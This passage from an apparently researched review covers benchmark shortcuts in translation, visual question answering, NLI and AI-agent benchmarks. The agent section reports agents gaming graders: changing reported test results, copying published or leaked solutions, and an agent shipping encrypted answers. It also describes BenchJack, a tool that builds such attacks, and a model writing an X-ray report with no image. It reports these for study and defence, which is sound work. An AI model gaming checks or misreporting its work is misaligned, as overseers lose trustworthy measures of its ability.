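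Developers have tried to correct this in training. Google trained MetricX-24 on artificial examples that included fluent translations unrelated to their source. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained a metric to predict the difference in quality between two translations of the same source. The source is equally difficult for both translations, so knowing its difficulty doesn't help predict the difference.

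According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, the official segment-level measure at WMT26 was a version of PDP. The labels suited this measure because annotators saw three translations of a text at once. By then, Perrella and Proietti had joined the organising committee (WMT, 2026). WMT's planned baselines for the scoring task included BLEU, COMET-22 and several language models, but no sentinels.

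### When comparing across sources is the point

Unlike within-source comparison, pooled comparison measures whether a metric can tell good translations from bad ones in absolute terms. A company deciding which of 1,000 translated sentences need correction has only one translation of each. The metric that gave 70, 60, 70 and 60 would be useless to it, because one of the poor translations of source B gets the same score as the best translation of source A. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge this and say that absolute judgement should count in the evaluation, but they leave the design of a fair test to future work.

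Source difficulty is also useful to know. The WMT25 organisers selected harder texts with a difficulty estimator that, much like the source-only sentinel, received only the source. This was suitable because they were assessing the texts rather than particular translations.

One WMT26 task again required absolute judgement. Systems had to decide whether each translation was free of errors, so that people could publish it without checking. A source-only system would probably do better than chance, because simple texts are more likely to have error-free translations. Its score would be a useful baseline for the other entries, which are supposed to find errors in the translation itself.

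## Questions about images: high scores without the image

In visual question answering, a system receives an image and answers a question about it, such as "How many bikes are there?" The easiest way to check whether the system needs the image is to withhold it. In 2026, a small language model that can't process images got the highest score on a benchmark of chest X-ray questions. It beat much larger models that had the X-rays, as well as radiologists.

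### People, templates and language models as question writers

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) describes the dataset behind the first VQA challenge. For each photograph, the researchers had three crowd workers write one question each, asking them to "stump this smart robot" with a question that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer. Ten other workers then answered each question. A system got full marks for an answer that at least three of the ten had given, and partial marks if only one or two had.

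The instructions told workers to write questions that require the image. But the workers were looking at the image as they wrote, and people rarely ask about things they can't see. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, and that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". These shortcuts came from what the workers chose to ask, so they could exist even if every label was accurate.

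Later datasets often use software instead of people to write the questions. VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos of rooms, was made mostly by filling in templates with counts and measurements from scanned scenes. For ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 chest X-ray questions, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn radiologists' reports into multiple-choice questions without seeing the X-rays. GPT-4o took some answer options from the reports and invented others, so the options may differ in ways that reveal the answer, as the Story Cloze endings did. None of the pipeline's seven automatic validators tested whether a question could be answered without the X-ray.

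### The first VQA challenge and its balanced successor

Agrawal and colleagues published question-only baselines with the dataset. Always answering "yes" scored 29.7%. A neural network given only the question scored 50.4%, and adding the image raised this to 57.8%. People scored 83.3% with the image and 40.8% without it. Common sense can't explain all of the question-only network's score, because it was about ten points higher than the score of people who couldn't see the image either. The network had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions and could learn what the workers who wrote them tended to ask.

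To break the correlation, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original. The workers picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten more people then answered the question for the new image. As with the paired claims in the revised argument task, a system that ignores the images normally gets one of each pair wrong.

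| System, trained on the original data | Original test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% |
| Question-only network | 48.2% | 41.4% |
| Similar network with the image | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 challenge | 60.4% | 54.2% |

These drops understate the effect, because about 121,000 of the 214,000 questions in the balanced test were the original ones. If the systems did as well on those as before, MCB must have scored about 46% on the new images and the question-only network about 32.5%.

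The order of the systems did not change. MCB's score was inflated, but its lead over the others was not due to the question alone. HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs and answered correctly for both in only 13.5%. Training on the balanced data raised the share of pairs it got fully right to 17.7%.

For 22% of the questions, workers couldn't find a suitable image. One such question was "What color is the banana?", which required a picture of a banana that wasn't yellow. In cases like this, the question predicts the answer because of a fact about the world, and balancing the dataset would require very unusual photographs.

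### A text-only model on chest X-rays

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a text-only, 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers. On the benchmark's private test set, this "super-guesser", as they called it, outscored all the multimodal models they compared it with, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. It also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

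Contamination is unlikely, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA and the test set is private. The super-guesser must have learned patterns that the training and test questions share, as expected when the same pipeline generated both. It gives the same answer to the same question for every patient, so pairing each question with X-rays that require different answers would show that it is a shortcut solution.

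This undermines Pal and colleagues' earlier claim that AI had, for the first time, consistently exceeded experts at interpreting chest X-rays. The best of three radiology residents scored 77.3% on 200 questions, while Google's medical model MedGemma scored 83.8%. Since a model without X-rays can also beat human readers on ReXVQA, doing so is not evidence of skill at reading X-rays. The residents also hadn't studied 100,000 earlier questions from the same source.

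As with any partial-input baseline, the super-guesser's score does not prove that another model, such as MedGemma, ignored the images. But a model that receives images can learn the same kind of shortcut. *SurgCheck* (2026) tested a model trained on questions about surgical images. On questions about the surgeon's action, its accuracy fell only from 79.4% to 72.6% without the images. When the researchers restored the images but reworded the questions to include fewer clues to the answer, accuracy dropped to 29.7%.

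### Training on the test set as an audit

Many benchmarks come without training data, so designers can't always train a guesser on separate questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose training on the test set before release. They split it into five parts, train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that no question is scored with a model trained on it. The gain over the model's score before this training measures how much a system could learn from patterns in the benchmark.

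| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained on other parts | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | – |

The GPT-4o column gives plain accuracy and the Qwen columns use a different scoring rule, so only the pattern is comparable. The large gains are on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which both use templates. For example, in CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2".

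MMMU, a collection of college-level questions, has the opposite pattern. Qwen learned almost nothing from the other parts, but GPT-4o answered more than half of the questions without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining. The questions are also public, so GPT-4o may have memorised some of them.

Testing a model without images or additional training can miss shortcuts that this audit finds. Before that training, Qwen scored about the same without images on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, even though MMStar's designers had removed questions that language models could answer blind. Training then raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on VSI-Bench.

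Competitors don't need the test answers to exploit such patterns. Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score with the video rose from 36.7 to 57.1, and its score without the video rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from learning which answers tend to go with the templates.

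They then wrote filters that removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, mostly those with predictable answers. The trained model's score fell to 32.0 without the video and to 48.7 with it, widening the gap from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the increase came from which questions were removed. The trained model still beat the untrained one, but its lead shrank from 20.4 points to 17.4. The filters also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones.

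### General models without the image

Asadi and colleagues also tested four general models that they had not trained on the benchmarks: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six benchmarks, the models' accuracy without images averaged 70–80% of their accuracy with images.

That ratio overstates the problem because random guessing also scores above zero. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, guessing would score 20%, which is 31% of GPT-5.1's 65.5%. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. The counts from their own filtering experiment don't fit this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9% of MedXpertQA-MM correctly without images and 77.8% with them, so the gain was slightly larger than the accuracy without images.

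For that experiment, they removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, then scored the models again on the rest.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
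| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The swaps mean little because Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by only about five questions on the filtered MMMU-Pro and had led by only about eight on the full MedXpertQA-MM.

The filter also removes lucky guesses. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the filter would remove about half of the benchmark even if the wording gave no clues to the answers. The low scores on the remaining questions are partly due to the filter, since a model that repeated its answers from the run without images would score zero. Similar caution applies to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), where at least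 one of five models was right without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions.

Repeated attempts help separate luck from knowledge. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 visual tasks without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts, so this benchmark does require the visual input.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy was lower in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects than when they left out the image without comment. They suggest that the model uses more hidden patterns when it proceeds as if it had an image. They did not examine its internal workings, and a model told that the image is missing might simply be more cautious. In either case, the usual test can underestimate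 how many questions a model can answer without the image.

A model can also succeed without specific training or relevant knowledge. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task about volume because the answers had a fixed layout.

### Medical knowledge and the missing X-ray

A good doctor also uses knowledge to narrow down the answer before looking at an image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept this in *MedQA-MM*, arguing that a patient's age or sex may be clinically necessary information and that a clue is a shortcut only if it bypasses what the particular question is meant to test. Brown and colleagues are stricter and count anything that makes the image redundant as a shortcut, including a model's knowledge of how tall refrigerators usually are.

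Wang and colleagues tested 13 model configurations on six medical benchmarks. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. Many of these questions include details about the patient, so some of the 54.0% probably reflects useful medical knowledge.

To isolate a clue with no medical content, the team took 306 questions whose right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others and edited the options to remove this difference without changing their medical meaning. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, and models chose the edited wrong options more often. Those 6.6 points are hard to attribute to medical knowledge, but they are much smaller than the 54.0% that models scored without the image.

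The defence is weaker when the question only names a finding. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that received the X-rays, but always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%. The text-only model mostly said "yes", and its medical knowledge was of little use. It scored 91.8% on a group of questions where the finding was always present, and 46.4% on a group where "yes" and "no" were about equally common.

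Lotfinia and colleagues then kept each question but swapped in another patient's X-ray, much as Goyal and colleagues had paired images. A system that reads X-rays should change a correct answer when the new patient's label is the opposite. MedGemma 1.5, which does receive images, changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the new label was the opposite and 23.9% when it was the same. It was therefore using the X-ray, but not reliably. LLaVA-Med, another medical model, answered "yes" to every question.

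On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Pal and colleagues had found the opposite order on ReXVQA. The two studies used different systems and readers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, but the result does show that ReXVQA is weak support for a general claim that AI reads chest X-rays better than doctors.

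The same doubt applies to exams written for doctors. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions from Polish specialist medical exams. Only GPT-5.6 beat the approximate human score. The models got more from the question text than from the image, and did worse on questions where the image mattered most.

Answers drawn from knowledge can therefore be evidence that a model answers medical questions well, but not that it can read the image. A text-only model must give the same answer about any two patients whose questions are worded identically, even if only one of them has a collapsed lung. Asadi and colleagues add that a model should ask for a missing image instead of answering. GPT-5 was given no X-ray but still wrote a structured radiology report, reporting no acute abnormality.

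## Software agents 2026: when a checking program decides what counts as success

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or browse the web over many steps. In SWE-bench, a widely used test of such agents, the agent gets a description of a real problem in a software project and changes the project's code. A program then runs a set of tests on the new code and counts the task as solved if they pass, without an annotator looking at the result.

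In the earlier cases, a system could only try to match a label or a human score. An agent works, sometimes for hours, in an environment that it can search and alter, and a checking program then scores what it leaves behind. Passing the check usually means the job is done, but a shortcut is possible wherever the check doesn't fully match what the task requires.

### Kinds of gap

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, sort these gaps into five kinds:

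- Published answers: the agent can find a solution online.
- Answers in the environment: a reference solution or hidden test is within the agent's reach.
- Predictable data: the program that generated the task left a pattern that gives away the answer.
- Revealing feedback: repeated scores let the agent work out a hidden target.
- Faulty graders: the checking program gives credit for missing or invalid work.

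It isn't always obvious that using a published solution is a shortcut. One task in a benchmark called AutoLab asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts items in order. An agent got full marks by submitting a published network of 60 comparisons, which is correct and as short as the best one known. The agent's record shows no search of its own. Shao and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the benchmark was meant to test whether agents can discover such a network. Looking one up would be sensible if the aim were only to obtain a good network.

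Checking programs can also reject correct work. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, corrected 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine relied on outside software that had since changed, and eight gave too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one task's instructions specified a database query in the PostgreSQL dialect, but its tests required Spark SQL. After the corrections, the score of Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%, evidently because faulty tasks had caused some of its earlier failures.

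Partial credit creates a further problem, because an agent can complete a step and later undo it. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) compared pairs of runs that ended with the same goals met. When credit was based on the most progress reached at any point, the run built to exploit this rule scored 0.252 higher on average than the other run in the pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. When credit was based only on the final state, both runs necessarily scored the same.

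### Five cases of inflated scores

Shao and colleagues call a benchmark's procedure valid if an agent needs the intended ability to score well. They measure a failure of validity by the difference between two scores on the same task:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score an agent gets through the gap, and S_intended is the score without it. The second score can come from running the task again after a repair, or from comparable runs that didn't use the gap. Shao and colleagues had such a comparison in five cases:

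| Benchmark | Kind of gap | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Faulty grader | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | Faulty grader | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Revealing feedback | 0.835 |
| MLS-Bench | Predictable data | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Published answers | 0.447 |

The WildClawBench grader gave full marks to an empty submission, so the whole score was spurious. An agent could have received full marks without planning to cheat, just by failing to produce its file.

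The MLS-Bench case most resembles that of the word "not" in the argument task. The MLS-Bench task was to work out from data which variables cause which, but the program that generated the data listed causes before their effects. A method that considered only earlier variables as possible causes scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without that restriction. Shuffling the variables would remove this advantage.

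In Frontier Science, a set of research problems, many agents found the paper on which a problem was based and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source scored 0.850 on average, and the others 0.403. This comparison is less clean than comparing scores before and after a benchmark is repaired, because runs were not randomly assigned to find the paper.

These are selected cases, not benchmark averages. EdgeBench's designers had reported two of them, and Shao and colleagues built the MLS-Bench case as a probe. The values of G show how much an agent can gain by using a gap, not how many agents do so.

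The study also separately audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. A language model examined the record of each run for three things: an available gap, use of that gap or a fault in the grader itself, and undeserved credit for the result. It flagged 67.0% of the runs from Frontier Science and 66.7% of those from AutoLab, but at most 21.7% in any other group and none in five groups. Frontier Science supplied 331 of the 431 flagged runs. Outside it, the rate was about 5%, even though five of the other groups contained only runs chosen because they already looked suspicious.

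The Frontier Science figure also covers only successful runs. Two models made 960 attempts and 494 passed, so the 331 flagged runs are about 34% of all attempts. The true number may be somewhat higher, because in a check against human labels the judge caught only 29 of 38 runs that had copied a source, though it also wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

### The OWE-Bench audit

In November 2026, an audit of a different benchmark found almost no inflation. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) had 14 models attempt 26 engineering tasks eight times each, for a total of 2,912 trials. The tasks included designing an electric aircraft and making database software faster. Language models reviewed every trial, and people checked each finding that counted.

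The team found attempts to exploit the benchmark in 38 trials, or 1.3%. Thirty of these had already scored zero. The team set the other eight scores to zero, which lowered no model's mean by more than 0.13 percentage points and left every rank unchanged. Each mean covers 208 trials, so changing one perfect score to zero would have lowered it by 0.48 points. Even the exploits that worked therefore gained little. Some submissions, for instance, returned stored copies of the public example parts and scored barely above the starting solution.

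Cole and colleagues had designed the benchmark to prevent such exploits. Agents submit their work to a separate, offline checking program, which uses its own clean copy of the checking code and tests the work on hidden cases. Before release, the team also told agents to maximise their scores without doing the engineering, and in some trials gave them the checking program's source code. Roughly 400 proposed tasks passed the automated checks, but only 26 made it into the benchmark.

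The human check guards against false alarms in the 1.3% figure, but it doesn't catch exploits that the first reviewers missed. Still, missed exploits would have to outnumber the ones found many times over to change the averages much.

### How both results can be true

The two studies measure different things. Across a whole benchmark,

average inflation = share of runs that gain from a gap × average G in those runs

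In OWE-Bench, eight of 2,912 trials is 0.27%. Even if all eight had gone from zero to a perfect score, the average over all models would have risen by only 0.27 points. If a third of all runs gained 0.447 each, the average would rise by about 15 points. A moderate G can therefore ruin a benchmark if most agents come across the gap, while even a large G may barely affect the ranking when few do.

The share of attempts that use shortcuts depends heavily on the benchmark. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO, a test of making software faster, exploited the benchmark in ways its correctness tests missed. OWE-Bench's rate is low even though its software tasks are similar, so subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference. In Shao and colleagues' audit, five groups had no flagged runs, which also suggests that the share depends on the benchmark.

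The number of shortcuts a study finds also depends on how it defines them. OWE-Bench counts a trial as a shortcut only if the agent's commands show it pursuing the score without doing the intended work. Shao and colleagues also count ordinary web searches if the searches replace the ability being tested. OWE-Bench allows agents to look up published methods but excludes tasks in which adapting those methods leaves too little to do.

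An agent that rarely cheats can still produce solutions that fail on cases it hasn't seen. Cole and colleagues could compare scores on provided and hidden cases for 21 OWE-Bench tasks, and solutions scored 18 points higher on the cases provided to the agents. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points. In one task, it gave a database program shortcuts that relied on quirks of the practice data. The model would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if it had been scored on the provided cases.

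Some of the 18-point gap comes from two tasks whose hidden cases deliberately covered new machines or regions. Without those tasks, the gap is 12 points, which is still far larger than the effect of the exploits. It would have gone into the official scores if the checking program had used only the provided cases.

### What an attacker can do

Both audits looked at what agents had done. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for attacks that agents could carry out. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's software, list its flaws and build a working attack. The attack must go through the official scoring procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

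BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and WebArena, a test of web browsing. On nine of the ten, its attacks achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks were too different for one attack to cover them all.

These results are weak evidence of how agents normally score. On SWE-bench Verified, the attack worked by changing the reported test results. Shao and colleagues flagged 23 of 106 suspicious-looking runs on the same benchmark, and all 23 involved finding an existing answer. An agent trying to fix a bug may well come across an old solution, but interfering with the grader takes more deliberate effort.

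Finding existing answers, even by accident, can distort a model's published score. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Roughly a quarter of its correct answers were copied from the project's history. Without those answers, the score would be about 61%, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

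Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch each benchmark, after which the original attack almost always failed. But when BenchJack examined the patched versions, it found new attacks, and the share of vulnerable tasks had dropped by more than half on only four benchmarks. For those four, up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero for WebArena and OSWorld, a test of using desktop programs. Zero means that BenchJack found no more attacks, which doesn't prove that none exist.

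The other benchmarks had a more basic problem. In some, for example, the agent and the grader shared an environment, so the grader had to rely on files that the agent could change. Wang and colleagues argue that such benchmarks need to be redesigned, because patching individual flaws leaves the shared environment in place.

### Patched tests and corrected leaderboards

Developers who report scores have begun making such repairs themselves. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models that the company tested on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Poolside found that the official versions of all four were vulnerable to some degree, because agents could find solutions in the project history or online. It removed the leaked history, offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and ran all its tests on the patched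 versions. A language model and human reviewers then checked the runs and found no significant exploitation.

This makes Poolside's own scores more credible, but not necessarily its comparison with rivals. The larger model, Laguna M.1, scored 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified, against 76.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Most of the rivals' figures came from their developers' announcements, and those developers may have used the unpatched versions.

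Poolside also cites a public correction by Terminal-Bench, whose maintainers distinguish cheating, in which a submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about particular tasks, from "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a loophole during a run. The maintainers removed OB-1, an agent whose software contained encrypted solutions, and its developers apologised publicly. They also removed Pilot, whose developers had uploaded the tests along with the agent and said this was an accident. ForgeCode stayed on the leaderboard, but the maintainers rescored to zero several trials in which it had downloaded a solution and put it in its own instructions.

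Submitters must now provide a full record of every successful trial, and a language model checks these records for exploits. This makes it possible to correct a score without discarding the whole entry. A correction does not always change the ranking. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports an earlier case in which OB-1 had to repeat its tests with the proper time limits and came first again.

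Terminal-Bench also keeps changing. Version 4.0 fixed more tasks, adjusted their time and memory limits, and dropped tasks that had become too easy. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Agent software that depends on the format

An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model. The harness is the software around the model, including instructions, memory and rules for using tools. Developers can have a coding agent rewrite the harness repeatedly and keep the versions that score best. The risk is that the new harness exploits patterns specific to the benchmark.

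The usual safeguard is to test the harness on tasks that were not used to develop it. This catches a rule such as "for question 17, open this document", but not a rule that works throughout the benchmark, because the new tasks have the same format as the old ones. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In those documents, 95.2% of the statements giving a unit, such as "in millions of dollars", come directly before a table. A harness could learn to look for the unit there, and the rule would work on both old and new questions but fail if the documents were laid out differently.

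Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the tasks, answers and scoring the same and change features that shouldn't matter, which may include file names, folder layout and tool names. In the main experiments, they changed the format of search results and problem descriptions, and the order of fields in a tool's output. A program checks that each change leaves the task intact.

The test compares gains, not raw scores, since a new format might make the tasks harder for any harness. If R(H) is the score of the rewritten harness and R(H₀) that of the original one, then

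gain = R(H) − R(H₀)

loss of gain = gain in the old format − gain in the new format

In one OfficeQA experiment, a rewritten harness gained 8.16 points on 49 development questions, but it scored 5.10 points below the original harness when the search results came in another format.

Zhu and colleagues built this test into a method called CHASE. One coding agent improves the harness, and another looks for a format change that destroys the improvement. If the loss also appears on fresh tasks, later versions of the harness must withstand that change. The team compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, a method that relies on held-out tasks.

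The clearest results come from invented accounting tasks with shortcuts that the researchers had planted and could remove:

| Harness | With shortcuts | Without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

HarnessEvolve scored highest when the shortcuts were available, but most of its gain disappeared without them. The original harness also lost 67 points, so the model must have been using the planted shortcuts before anyone rewrote the harness. Without the shortcuts, CHASE did much better than the others but still failed most of the tasks.

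On real programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the effect was smaller. Each harness made 105 runs, five on each of 21 tasks. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of successes:

| Harness | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 60 |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 |

HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points, while CHASE's fell from 11.43 to 10.48. But HarnessEvolve's drop reflects only four fewer successes with its own harness and one more with the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours CHASE, because CHASE had already required its harness to withstand the same change, though on other tasks.

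HarnessEvolve scored highest on the held-out questions from the first OfficeQA collection, with 69.3% against 68.9% for CHASE. A second collection, with different documents, is a fairer test because neither method had used it. On that collection, CHASE scored 30.4%, the original harness 27.0% and HarnessEvolve 24.1%. The difference between the two rewritten harnesses was statistically significant.

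## How organisers test for shortcuts

Researchers have five main ways to look for shortcuts, all of which appear in the cases so far. In the table, a positive result is one that points to a shortcut.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Part of the input predicts the labels | Patterns that span the whole input, or that the baseline was too weak to find |
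| Cue statistics | A particular feature correlates with a label | Features that nobody counted |
| Adversarial test set | The system does worse when the suspected cue stops working | Dependence on other cues |
| Handicapped entry | The ranking rewards something other than the missing ability | Flaws that this handicap doesn't expose |
| Re-collected data | The score depended on something that changed between collections | Proxies that both collections share |

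Natural language inference (NLI) is a useful example because researchers have tried nearly all of these tests on it. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

### How workers wrote the hypotheses

SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI in earlier sections) are two widely used NLI datasets. SNLI has about 570,000 pairs based on photo captions, and MultiNLI covers several kinds of text. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. As in the Story Cloze Test, each label recorded what the worker was trying to write.

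In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis, plus short character sequences for MultiNLI.

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
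| MultiNLI, other genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |

Words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, because an easy way to write a true sentence is to replace a detail with something more general. Neutral hypotheses often added a detail ("tall", "sad") or a reason ("because"). "Nobody", "no", "never" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction, since a sleeping person can't be doing what the caption describes. "Cat" did too, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

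Length was another cue. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven words or fewer, while half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. No single cue word was very common, and none of the five words that most strongly signalled contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must have come from many small cues.

Some of the annotators' habits may have come from their instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the sample entailment "There are animals outdoors". The sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses like this became a sign of neutral hypotheses.

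### When a partial-input baseline succeeds

Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67% of SNLI test items correctly. A system could therefore label most of SNLI without the premise, but this result alone doesn't show that the leading systems did so. The team also split the test items into "easy" ones, which the classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. DIIN, a strong system at the time, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The team concluded that such systems rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

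The gap suggests that DIIN relies partly on shortcuts. But the hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard item wrong by definition, so DIIN's 72.7% on those items must have come from the premise or from subtler cues. Some hard items may also be hard for reasons unrelated to cues.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that a model trained without premises has to learn cues, but a model trained on both sentences may still learn the task properly. To test this, they took SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had her walking an ox in a green field. The new premise had the ox carrying her through the Sahara, which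 changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer when the premise was edited. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, got about 73% of the 300 edited items right, so it was clearly using the premise. But it scored 91% on the normal test set, and only 42% on the edited items whose correct label changed from neutral to entailment. The claim in Srikanth and Rudinger's title that models "don't" ignore context is therefore too strong, even if some of the edited items were simply harder. Their conclusion is more careful, saying that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning sign but doesn't prove that full systems ignore the rest of the input.

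How much models depend on partial input also varies between datasets. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with one from a random other pair, which should make almost any hypothesis neutral. They then counted how often a model changed its answer on items it had called entailment or contradiction. Models trained on MultiNLI did so in only 47–82% of cases. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test where some questions have no answer in the passage, question-only baselines were also strong, yet full models changed their answer at least 97% of the time. The strength of the baseline did not predict how much the full models depended on partial input.

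This swap test has limits too. A model that just counts shared words would pass, because a random premise seldom shares many words with the hypothesis. The test was also unsuitable for SNLI, whose captions are so alike that only 70% of a sample of swapped pairs were neutral. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to the training data of T5, a Google language model, its rate of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, but its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%, so it may only have learned to recognise unrelated sentences.

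### When a partial-input baseline fails

A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline scores near chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by making three copies of every SNLI pair, one for each label, and replacing the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model that is also given the premise can get the label directly from it.

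A premise-only baseline would catch this, so they built a second version that defeats both baselines. It adds one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

| Code in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
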